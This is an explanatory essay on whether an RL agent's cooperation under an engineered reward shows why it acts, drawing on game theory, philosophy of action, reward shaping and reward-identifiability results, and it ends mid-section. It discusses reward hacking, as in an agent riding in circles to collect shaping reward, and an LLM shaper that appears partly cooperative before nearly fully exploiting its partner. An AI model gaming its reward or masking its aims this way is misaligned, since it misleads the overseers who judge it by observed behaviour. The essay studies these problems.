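# Whether good behaviour under an engineered reward shows why a learned agent acts

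## The question, with one game and three agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the program observes, and whatever it keeps in memory, to what it does. AI researchers call a program that runs such a policy an agent, meaning only that it takes in its surroundings and acts on them.

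Some tasks come with a score, such as the points in a video game, but designers who want an agent to cooperate, keep promises or follow a rule often have to change that score until the behaviour they want earns a higher score than the alternatives. The result is an engineered reward. If it works, the agent does what its designers want in every case they have observed, and the agent and its designers are in behavioural agreement.

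Does that agreement show why the agent acts as it does? The agent might cooperate because cooperation benefits the other party, which is probably what the designers intended. It might also cooperate because cooperation earns reward, or because some irrelevant cue has always accompanied the cooperative option. The answer matters in practice because designers will put the agent into situations that training did not include, and what it does there depends on which explanation is true.

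### A game with a payment

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of the conflict between private advantage and joint benefit. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version below, each cell lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

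A player that cares only about its own payoff should defect. Defecting earns it 5 instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Suppose the designers add a bonus *p* to the agent's reward whenever it cooperates. If its partner cooperates, the agent now gets 3 + *p* for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so cooperation is better if *p* is above 2. If its partner defects, the agent gets *p* for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperation is better if *p* is above 1. The designers set *p* to 3. Any value above 2 makes cooperation better whatever the partner does, so the agent, which cannot see its partner's choice in advance, does not need to guess it.

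Every round, a display shows the agent the payoff table, the size of the payment and the two options, each with a coloured label. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a function of the variables that the agent observes before it decides, so a policy cannot respond to anything outside those variables. If the payment never appeared on the display and left no trace in the agent's memory, the agent could not choose differently in rounds with and without a payment, even though the payment had shaped its policy during training.

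Now imagine that three training runs, all with the same reward, produce three different agents.

The *joint-payoff agent* adds its own game payoff to its partner's and picks the option with the larger total. It ignores the payment.

The *payment agent* adds its own game payoff to the payment and picks the option with the larger total. It ignores what its partner gets.

The *label agent* picks the option with the green label. In training the green label was always on cooperation.

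The sums for the two agents that do sums come out as follows.

| | Joint-payoff agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner cooperates** | cooperate 3 + 3 = 6; defect 5 + 0 = 5 | cooperate 3 + 3 = 6; defect 5 + 0 = 5 |
| **Partner defects** | cooperate 0 + 5 = 5; defect 1 + 1 = 2 | cooperate 0 + 3 = 3; defect 1 + 0 = 1 |

Both agents cooperate in either case. When the partner cooperates, the two agents' sums contain the same numbers, but the second number is the partner's payoff for one agent and the designers' payment for the other. The label agent also cooperates, without doing any arithmetic. The designers wanted the joint-payoff agent, but in all three runs they see an agent that cooperates every time.

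### Three answers to "why did it cooperate?"

Someone who asks why one of these agents cooperated could be asking about its history. In that case, the answer is that cooperation earned more reward in training, so the training algorithm strengthened whatever in the network led to cooperation. This explanation, including the role of reward, is true of all three agents.

The question could also be about the agent's motive, meaning what its choice depends on now. The three agents differ in this: one's choice depends on its own gain and its partner's, another's on its own gain and the payment, and the third's on the colour green. Training an agent with a payment does not imply that it cooperates for the payment. The joint-payoff agent was trained with the payment, but its choice depends on both players' gains. It is easy to confuse the history with the motive because the payment is so prominent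 in the history.

Or the question could be about the mechanism, the computation that turns the display into a choice. One network might add up the payoffs each round, while another might have stored the right answer for every payoff table it is likely to be given. If their choices change in the same way whenever the payoffs change, they have the same motive but different mechanisms.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) separates the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which someone acts. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping is a reason why he was absent, but it was not a consideration in favour of staying away. Sandis notes that how a machine was programmed and the environment it behaves in are reasons why it behaves as it does. The training history of the three agents is a reason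 of the same kind.

We need a finer distinction, between the considerations that count in favour of an act and the one that leads to it. Its usual source is "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1963 and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A person can have both, and perform the action, yet not do it for that reason. Davidson takes up an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, in which a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal, knows that one signals by raising an arm, and raises his arm. He had a reason to raise it, but he didn't necessarily raise it because of that reason; he might have been waving to a friend. Davidson argued that this "because" is causal, so a reason explains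 an action only if it helped to bring the action about.

The causal part is disputed. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers before 1963 thought that reasons could not cause anything, and Davidson deserves most of the credit for reversing that opinion. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, defends the causal view but thinks Davidson's argument for it is faulty, since opponents such as Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have found other ways to meet his challenge. Both camps still have to explain what separates the reason the driver had from the reason he acted on.

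The game reproduces the driver's situation if the payment agent also counts a tenth of its partner's payoff. The agent then has some stake in its partner's gain, which cooperation increases. Against a cooperating partner, it scores cooperation at 3 + 0.3 + 3 = 6.3 and defection at 5. Without the partner's tenth, the scores would be 6 and 5, and it would still cooperate. Without the payment, they would be 3.3 and 5, and it would defect. The same holds against a defecting partner. So the agent has the consideration that the designers hoped for and does what that consideration favours, but it does so because of the payment.

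An aim can also serve a further aim. In one of Davidson's examples, James goes to church to please his mother, but he may want to please her because he enjoys it or because he thinks it is his duty. Similarly, an agent that cooperates for the payment may want the payment itself or something else that the payment helps it get.

The payment agent resembles a well-known human example, Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price and does not cheat even an inexperienced customer. Kant denies that this is enough to show that the man acts from duty and principles of honesty, because "his own advantage required it", since a busy shop would lose customers if it cheated them.

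Kant wanted to know which acts have moral worth, not to predict behaviour, and nobody needs to credit or blame the payment agent. He also thought cases like the shopkeeper's were fairly easy to judge, and reserved his worry for people who do their duty and also enjoy it. His confidence presumably rests on what everyone knows about shopkeepers and their need for customers. Designers don't know a newly trained policy that well. But they can still use Kant's method of removing a supposed motive and seeing whether the act continues. His next example is a man who helps others out of sympathy. Kant supposes that grief has extinguished the sympathy, and then considers the case in which the man still helps. In that case, sympathy cannot be why he continues.

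### Whether a network can have a motive at all

A neural network is a large set of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds, and a sceptic may feel that the words "reason" and "motive" do not apply to it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that large language models (networks trained on text to predict how it continues) or other AI systems have the forms of agency that people attribute to them. It considers the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words do refer to things, because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. According to the review, even if Grindrod is right, his argument leaves open whether the model carries out the mapping intentionally, so it cannot justify talk of a mind.

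Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, had already warned against "knows", "believes" and "thinks". He imagines that Alice asks both her friend Bob and a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob understands that a person has asked him something, has an idea of what she wants to know, and could check an atlas or argue the point. The language model at the core of the chatbot generates a likely continuation of a piece of text. Shanahan does not object to loose talk as such. Saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park does no harm, because nobody then expects the phone to behave like a person. Harm comes when a system's behaviour is so human-like that people who use such a word also attribute the rest of human psychology to the system.

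In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his subject is the proper use of words, and he rejects the reading of this as proof that machines cannot have beliefs. He thinks "belief" applies most naturally to a creature that checks whether the pot is full and then changes what it does. Less caution is needed as systems gain cameras, run code, control a robot and adjust to what they find. The agents in the game can do little of this. They only read a display and pick one of two options, so calling them kind or greedy would attribute far too much to them.

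But the question about motive can be asked without mentioning kindness or greed, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett showed with the example of a chess-playing computer. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the electrical events through the machine. From the design stance, one follows its program. From the intentional stance, one asks which move would be most rational, given the aim of checkmate and the information the machine has. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for the first two methods to be practical, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. Dennett did not claim that the machine really has beliefs and desires, and calling them "belief-analogues" instead would not change the predictions.

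Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made a stronger claim in *True Believers*, that being a believer is nothing more than being a system that this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance. A lectern doesn't qualify. One can "predict" that it will stay put because it wishes to remain at the centre of the civilised world, but everyone already knew it would stay put. Dennett adds that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it then works is an objective fact. One can accept that its success is objective and still doubt that predictability is all there is to belief.

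This suggests a modest definition of a motive as an outcome or feature of the situation that, if changed, would change the agent's choice. The payment is part of the payment agent's motive because that agent would defect without it. Ward and colleagues take a similar approach, which they explicitly offer as a way around Shanahan's warning. In their example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. Saying that she waters them for this reason means that she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

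The definition is easy to meet. Under it, a thermostat has a motive, the temperature of the room, and the label agent has one, the colour green. Ward and colleagues admit that their own behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it more fitting the better one can model a system as a rational agent. So the definition does not refute the sceptic. The 2026 review may be entirely right that networks lack genuine agency, but for each of the three agents, some changes would still end its cooperation and others would not. That fact implies nothing about feelings, understanding or blame.

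Mixed motives also complicate the definition. Ward and colleagues describe an Alice who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but who would keep her money if giving offered only one of these. An agent in the game can have mixed motives too, for example if it maximises the sum of its own game payoff, half its partner's payoff and half the payment. Against a cooperating partner, cooperation scores 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6 and defection 5, so it cooperates. Without either the partner's half or the payment half, cooperation scores only 4.5, and it defects. Against a defecting partner, cooperation scores 0 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 and defection 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and either consideration alone would be enough to make it cooperate. Someone who removed them one at a time would see no change in behaviour and might wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so a test sometimes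 has to remove several considerations together to reveal a motive.

Dennett allowed that two rival accounts of someone's beliefs and desires might predict about equally well, but he thought the possibility negligible in practice for human beings, who are complex and interact with the world in so many ways. The agents in the game interact with it in only one way, and three accounts fit their behaviour without error. The intentional stance also favours one of these accounts. Dennett says to begin with the desires a system ought to have, given its purpose, and to revise downward when predictions fail. For an agent whose purpose is to serve both players, the first desire to attribute is to increase the joint payoff, and no prediction will fail as long as the training rounds go on as before.

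## How an engineered reward produces cooperation

The same reward produced all three agents in the game. This is possible because a training algorithm uses the reward only to set how strongly it reinforces an act, and the reward contains no information about what led to the act.

### From reward to behaviour

Many reinforcement learning systems use a family of methods called policy gradients to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give the standard formula for the adjustment after one action:

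g = (G − b) ∇ log π(a | τ)

Here π(a | τ) is the probability the policy gave the action *a*, given τ, the agent's record of what it has observed and done so far. ∇ log π(a | τ) is the direction to move the parameters to make this action more likely after the same record. G is the return, the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. The baseline *b* is an estimate of the return the agent could expect from that situation. The algorithm adds a small multiple of *g* to the parameters. An action that led to more reward than expected becomes more likely, in proportion to the surplus, and one that led to less becomes less likely.

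The reward enters only through G and *b*. The other factor depends on the agent's record, its action and its current parameters.

A simple policy for the game has one parameter, θ, and cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 it cooperates half the time, and ∇ log π is 0.5 if the agent has just cooperated and −0.5 if it has just defected. If its partner cooperates, cooperation earns 6 with the payment of 3 and defection earns 5, and we can set the baseline at their average, 5.5. Then *g* is (6 − 5.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 if the agent cooperates and (5 − 5.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 if it defects. In both cases, adding *g* to θ raises the probability of cooperation from 50% to about 56%. Without the payment, the rewards are 3 and 5 and the baseline is 4, so *g* is −0.5 in both cases and the probability falls to about 38%.

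This policy has no inputs, so it cannot represent the engineered reward that shaped it. If the designers stopped training it and removed the reward, it would keep cooperating.

Some of a large network's parameters may respond to the partner's payoff, others to the payment and others to the colour of the label. After a well-rewarded act of cooperation, the algorithm moves each parameter in whichever direction makes cooperation more likely on that display, using the same value of G − *b* for all of them.

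Some designs let the agent observe its rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), each agent's history includes the rewards it has received. Altmann and colleagues train agents that receive only observations and their own past actions, and the update works in both cases.

### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the common description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward does not justify expecting a trained agent to aim at reward. In his account, reward changes the network so that certain kinds of action become more likely in certain kinds of situation. The result may or may not be what he calls a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward.

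Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so Turner expects training to build up routines for finding rubbish and putting it away. If the robot later works out that the button changes its network, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has never reinforced acts done for the sake of a press. He answers the suggestion that the robot might have been seeking reward from the start by saying that one could equally ask whether a robot in a blue room puts rubbish away to make the walls blue.

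Turner agrees with the objection that training favours agents that collect a lot of reward, whatever goes on inside them. But he argues that if reward always comes with reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects just as strongly as collecting reward. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

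This is a good reply to the claim that selection for reward must produce reward optimizers. It doesn't show that they are unlikely, since training also favours agents that aim at reward. Turner himself mentions a reason they might arise. If an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them may reinforce an aim at reward, while each task reinforces its own goal only in its own narrow context.

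Some theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms will find a policy with the highest possible reward. Turner thinks these theorems have no practical bearing on real agents, because they require far more exploration than any real agent could survive. He says that if they applied to people, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, people's learning algorithms would eventually lead them to go there and take it.

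In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. He also says he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model, which has already learned a great deal from text.

The essay *Two notions of a goal* adds that if training stops before deployment, the agent afterwards only chooses actions and no longer learns from reward, whereas people learn from reward while they act.

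After training, the payment agent will cooperate if the display shows a payment of 3, even if it no longer receives any reward. If the display shows no payment, it will defect, even if the designers are still crediting it with 3 points for cooperation out of its sight. So its motive is the displayed payment, which happened to match part of the reward in training.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

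Designers often add rewards without wanting to change which policy is best. If a task gives reward only at the end, an untrained agent may wander for a long time before it receives any, so they add rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) retells the standard example, which Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998. They rewarded an agent on a bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting the extra reward without reaching the goal.

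In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designers give each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to success. For a step from *s* to *s′* they add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 by which the algorithm multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted back to the start, the extra rewards are

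[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, along with γ^T Φ(s_T) if the agent stops after T steps. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the end term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designers can remove the end term by giving every final state a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

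Suppose an agent can move from a start S to a halfway point A, and from A either on to a goal G or back to S. Reaching G earns 1 and ends the task. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0.5 and Φ(S) = Φ(G) = 0. The step from S to A adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The step from A to G adds 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which counts as −0.45 because it comes one step later, so the added rewards total 0. Going back to S instead loses the same 0.45, so a round trip earns nothing either.

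If a flat bonus of 0.5 for each arrival at A replaces the potential, finishing earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Going back and forth forever earns the bonus on every second step, for a total of 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63.

| Extra reward | Go from S to A to G | Cycle between S and A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 |
| Potential-based | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flat bonus of 0.5 at A | 1.4 | 2.63 |

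With these numbers, any flat bonus above about 0.21 makes cycling better than finishing.

The potential-based reward still helps an untrained agent, because the agent earns 0.45 on reaching A and does not have to find G by chance first. According to Bahrpeyma, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of estimated values, shaping with Φ has the same effect as starting the table at Φ. This holds provided that the learner chooses actions by comparing the values within a state.

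The theorem also has a converse. Other kinds of extra reward may be harmless in a particular environment, but only the potential-based form is guaranteed to be harmless in every environment. Bahrpeyma emphasises that the classical result assumes a potential that stays fixed during training. The result extends to changing potentials, as long as each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next.

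The guarantee for potential-based shaping concerns which policies are best for the reward. The three agents in the game always cooperate in training, so they are equally good under the same reward and would remain so after shaping. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to expect one of them rather than another.

Potential-based shaping could not have produced the agents' cooperation either. Each round contains one choice, and both options end the round, so shaping would add the same amount to both and defection would still earn more. The reward of 3 works because an agent gets it only for cooperating.

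### Bonuses and payments among several learners

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without an added reward, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Bahrpeyma reports that Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, so this kind of shaping can't make cooperation an equilibrium if it wasn't one already.

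But repeated games often have many equilibria, some cooperative and some not, and in these games the designers may only need to influence which one the learners reach. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) study such a case in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*. Their bonus is not potential-based, but it happens to preserve the relevant equilibria of their game.

Two households each want to run an appliance that draws 5 kW for ten hours, and both prefer the same starting time. If both start at that time, the extra demand drives up the price and each pays $500, for a total of $1000. If one waits ten hours, each pays $250 for power and the one that waits also bears $300 of inconvenience, for a total of $800. But the household that waits bears $550 of that total, so it would do better to move back to the preferred time and pay $500.

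Over many days the households could take turns. To study this, Perera and colleagues reduce the game to two options, keeping the preferred time or moving away from it. If both households keep it, each bears a cost of 1. If only one keeps it, that household bears no cost and the other bears 1 + *p*, where *p* is between 0 and 1. They compare three strategies. One always keeps the preferred time. The other two copy the opponent's choice from the previous day, but one starts at the preferred time and the other starts away from it, so they take turns when they play each other.

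An agent gets the bonus if it has given up something to lower the others' price and if its own cost and the population's cost are both below average. Perera and colleagues simulated two populations in which lower-cost strategies spread, with 1,000 runs per setting and *p* = 0.5. When players gave little weight to the future (a discount factor of 0.51), the populations mostly settled on keeping the preferred time. With the bonus they settled on taking turns, although the bonus did not change the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. Costs fell by about 25%, which matches the arithmetic, since a player that takes turns bears a cost of 0 one day and 1.5 the next, an average of 0.75 instead of 1.

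They also gave the bonus to only one of the two populations. Both populations then had lower costs than when neither had the bonus, but when players gave little weight to the future, the population without it benefited more.

Perera and colleagues measured costs and the strategies on which the populations converged. The researchers wrote the strategies in these simulations themselves, so the agents have no hidden motives. A copier takes its turn because its opponent did so the day before, and would do the same without the bonus. The bonus affects only how common copiers become. In a fuller model of household scheduling, the researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning. The bonus lowered costs there too, but they did not test what those agents' choices depended on.

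Altmann and colleagues change the equilibrium itself by having the agents transfer reward to one another. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it tells its neighbour how much reward it received. The neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that amount. The system then adds this difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's. With the payoffs in our game, an agent that repeatedly defects against a cooperator sends 5, the cooperator's average is 0, and the difference is −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Against a cooperator, an agent now earns 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is better in both cases.

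A fixed payment works only at a certain scale. If every payoff in our game were ten times as large, defecting against a cooperator would gain 20, and a payment of 3 would no longer be enough. Swapping the two payoffs works at any scale. To test this, Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards during training according to four schedules, including steady growth and exponential decay. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game and a twelve-player harvest game, with 20 runs of 4,000 training epochs each. They measured how often the agents cooperated, or the nearest equivalent, such as how long players in the harvest game kept finding apples. Three of the schedules made no significant difference to their method's results. The fourth, which at times brings the rewards close to zero, caused dips, but the results quickly recovered. A rival method with a fixed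 payment of 1 lost much of its cooperation in every case but one.

The agents kept cooperating when the payoffs changed, but this doesn't show why they cooperated, because agents with quite different motives would have done the same. Each schedule changed all the agents' rewards by the same formula, so the order of the payoffs almost always stayed the same. The training procedure also rescaled the returns in every epoch to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which largely cancelled such changes before the update.

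The agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could not have responded to the payments directly, because their input consists of the players' past moves and the payments are used only in the learning update. Altmann and colleagues note that if all the agents stopped the exchange, mutual defection would again be a possible equilibrium. That claim concerns where further learning might lead. An agent whose training had already ended would carry on as before, because its input would not have changed.

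### Agents that influence what their partners learn

An agent can also bring about cooperation by changing what its partner learns, a technique called opponent shaping. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested it in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. One agent, the naive learner, updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. The shaper could therefore learn from how its partner changed between episodes.

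Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each per round. When a shaper was paired with a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, but cut back early in training. It then held its cooperation at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further until the exploitation was almost complete. Anyone who stopped watching during the middle phase would have seen a partly cooperative agent.

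For a cooperative version, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation so that this became its best outcome. They left the partner's payoffs unchanged, so the partner could still gain in any single round by defecting. All the runs nevertheless ended in mutual cooperation, with 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for the partner, against a baseline of 1 each. The shaper's score includes the added reward, so the partner's score better indicates what cooperation was worth in the original game.

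They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, which is close to the reason our game's designers had in mind. In that variant's equilibrium, the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. The payoffs in our game show why. An agent that gets the total always does better by cooperating, like the joint-payoff agent. Its partner still gets only its own payoff, so it defects and earns 5 instead of 3. A reward that closely matches the intended reason can therefore produce worse results than a cruder one.

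Garcia Segura and colleagues evaluated each trained pair over 100 games and reported average payoffs and illegal moves. They also repeated the exploitation experiments with the options in reverse order and with a reworded prompt, and the shaper still succeeded. This shows that training does not depend on one particular wording. A given trained agent could still rely on some cue in its own prompt, because agents trained on different prompts could have learned different cues. Changing the payoffs shown to an already trained shaper would have revealed more about its motive.

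Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without adding a reward for it. They kept the ordinary payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and engineered the mixture of opponents instead. Each learning agent played half of its 100-round episodes against another learner and half against an opponent with a fixed strategy, drawn at random. It was not told which kind of opponent it faced. The agents came to cooperate with one another over ten random seeds and with two learning algorithms.

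Weis and colleagues explain cooperation as something that develops from exploitation. Training against varied opponents teaches an agent to work out, within an episode, whom it is playing and to adapt, which leaves it open to manipulation. When they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. They then trained two of these exploiters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

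Two further experiments support the first step. In one, Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were playing. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies and trained the agents only against another learner. The agents ended in mutual defection both times. These experiments concern the agents' history, since they show the conditions under which training produces cooperation.

One measurement comes closer to showing a motive. When an agent trained only on fixed strategies faced particular fixed opponents, its play moved towards the best reply to each within an episode, so its choices depended on what its opponent did. But that agent was not one of the final cooperators, and the payoffs never changed, so the result does not show whether a final cooperator would stop cooperating if cooperation no longer earned it more reward.

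## Why the training record leaves the motive open

Designers can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer what a trained agent is aiming for from what it did. An algorithm takes the agent's behaviour and searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step, under which that behaviour would be the best available. Ng and Russell published early algorithms of this kind in 2000 and also proved that infinitely many reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

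That is one of three separate reasons why behaviour leaves the motive open. The second is that different combinations of a goal and a way of deciding can produce the same behaviour. The third is that two policies can behave identically in every scored episode yet differ elsewhere.

### Many rewards with the same best policy

In the training rounds of the cooperation game, always cooperating is the best policy whether the reward is the joint payoff, the agent's own payoff plus the payment, or one point for choosing the green label. It is still optimal if every choice earns zero, because all policies then do equally well.

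*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how far this ambiguity extends for several kinds of data, assuming that the observer has an unlimited amount of each. Some changes to a reward function never alter which policies are best, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number or applying potential-based shaping. In the earlier example of an agent that travels from S through A to G, the agent might earn 0 for reaching A and 1 for reaching G, or 0.45 and 0.5. Both reward functions favour the same route, so an observer cannot tell from the route whether reaching A was worth anything in itself.

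A third change moves reward between the possible results of an action but keeps the average the same. Suppose the partner in the game cooperates half the time. The payment agent's sum for cooperating is 6 or 3, depending on what the partner does, with an average of 4.5. An agent that counted a flat 4.5 for cooperating would make the same choices. The reward for an event that cannot happen in the environment can also take any value without changing the agent's choices.

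Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best when the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts. It is harmless in the game, where each round contains one choice, and in tasks that never end. But if the traveller earns an extra 1 for every step, going straight to G earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while moving between S and A forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the traveller earns more by never finishing.

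Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is often harmless. If someone wants a reward function only to compute a good policy, any function with the same best policies will do. More generally, ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer to the observer's question. In the game, the joint payoff and the agent's own payoff plus the payment both predict cooperation as long as the rounds stay the same, but they predict different behaviour when the payment stops.

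An agent's mistakes can give extra information about its motive. A common model of an imperfect agent, which Skalse and colleagues also analyse, is the Boltzmann-rational policy. It chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βA), where A measures how good the option is compared with the best one and β measures how reliably the agent picks better options. If the partner cooperates half the time, cooperation beats defection by an average of 2 on the joint payoff and by 1.5 on the agent's own payoff plus the payment. With β = 1, an agent acting on the joint payoff would cooperate in 88% of rounds, and one acting on its own payoff plus the payment would cooperate in 82%.

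So an observer who knew β could tell them apart. But with a β of 4/3, the payment agent would also cooperate in 88% of rounds, because 4/3 × 1.5 = 2. To infer the goal from the mistakes, the observer has to know how the agent turns goals into choices.

### A goal and a way of deciding

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in its most general form. They considered a machine that observes a person, infers what the person wants and acts on it. People depart from rationality in systematic ways, so the machine has to infer the person's reward function and planner together. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy.

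To keep the problem simple, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the person's whole policy and the environment. It can predict every action, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. Even so, every reward function fits the policy, because some planner turns that function into the policy. Here are three pairs of planner and reward function that fit an agent that always cooperates.

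| Planner | Reward function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the highest reward | 1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting | cooperates |
| Choose the option with the lowest reward | −1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting | cooperates |
| Cooperate whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | cooperates |

For any planner *p* and reward *R* that produce a policy, the planner that does the opposite of *p* produces the same policy with −*R*. A machine that concluded the person's reward was −*R* and competently pursued it would do the reverse of what the person wanted.

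Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out descriptions nobody would seriously give, such as that a hungry person at a restaurant wants to starve and is extremely bad at it. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become one of the pairs in the table, for instance "reward 1 for whatever the policy does, and choose the highest reward". Those empty pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few more lines, so the pairs with *R* and −*R* are about equally simple.

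They also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the empty ones, because a full account of someone's biases has to be detailed. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would need to include the size of each effect. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with themselves.

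One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some contrived languages. The conjecture may also be wrong, because the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by representing the person's actual goals and biases. The true pair would then be about as simple as the empty ones, although simplicity still would not favour it over its reversed twin.

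A more ambitious reply is that the argument proves too much. One could split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in equally silly ways, yet physicists still find simplicity very useful. I think the best defence is to accept the parallel and answer that simplicity may be enough to predict what a person or a planet will do, but not enough to divide the prediction into the parts we care about. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can read one another because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions do not come from observation alone.

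How much of this applies to a trained agent depends on what one wants to know. An agent that maximises its own payoff plus the payment and an agent that minimises the negative of that sum would respond identically to every change in the display. If a motive is whatever would change an agent's choice, the two have the same motive. A rule that cooperates on every display differs from both, because it would still cooperate if the payment were removed. The ambiguity between planner and reward matters more to someone who wants to extract the goal and pursue it by other means, or who expects further training to improve the agent's planning without changing its goal.

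### Agreement wherever anyone keeps score

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed an observer who knows the whole policy. Designers have only the training record, and two policies can match throughout that record but differ in situations it doesn't cover.

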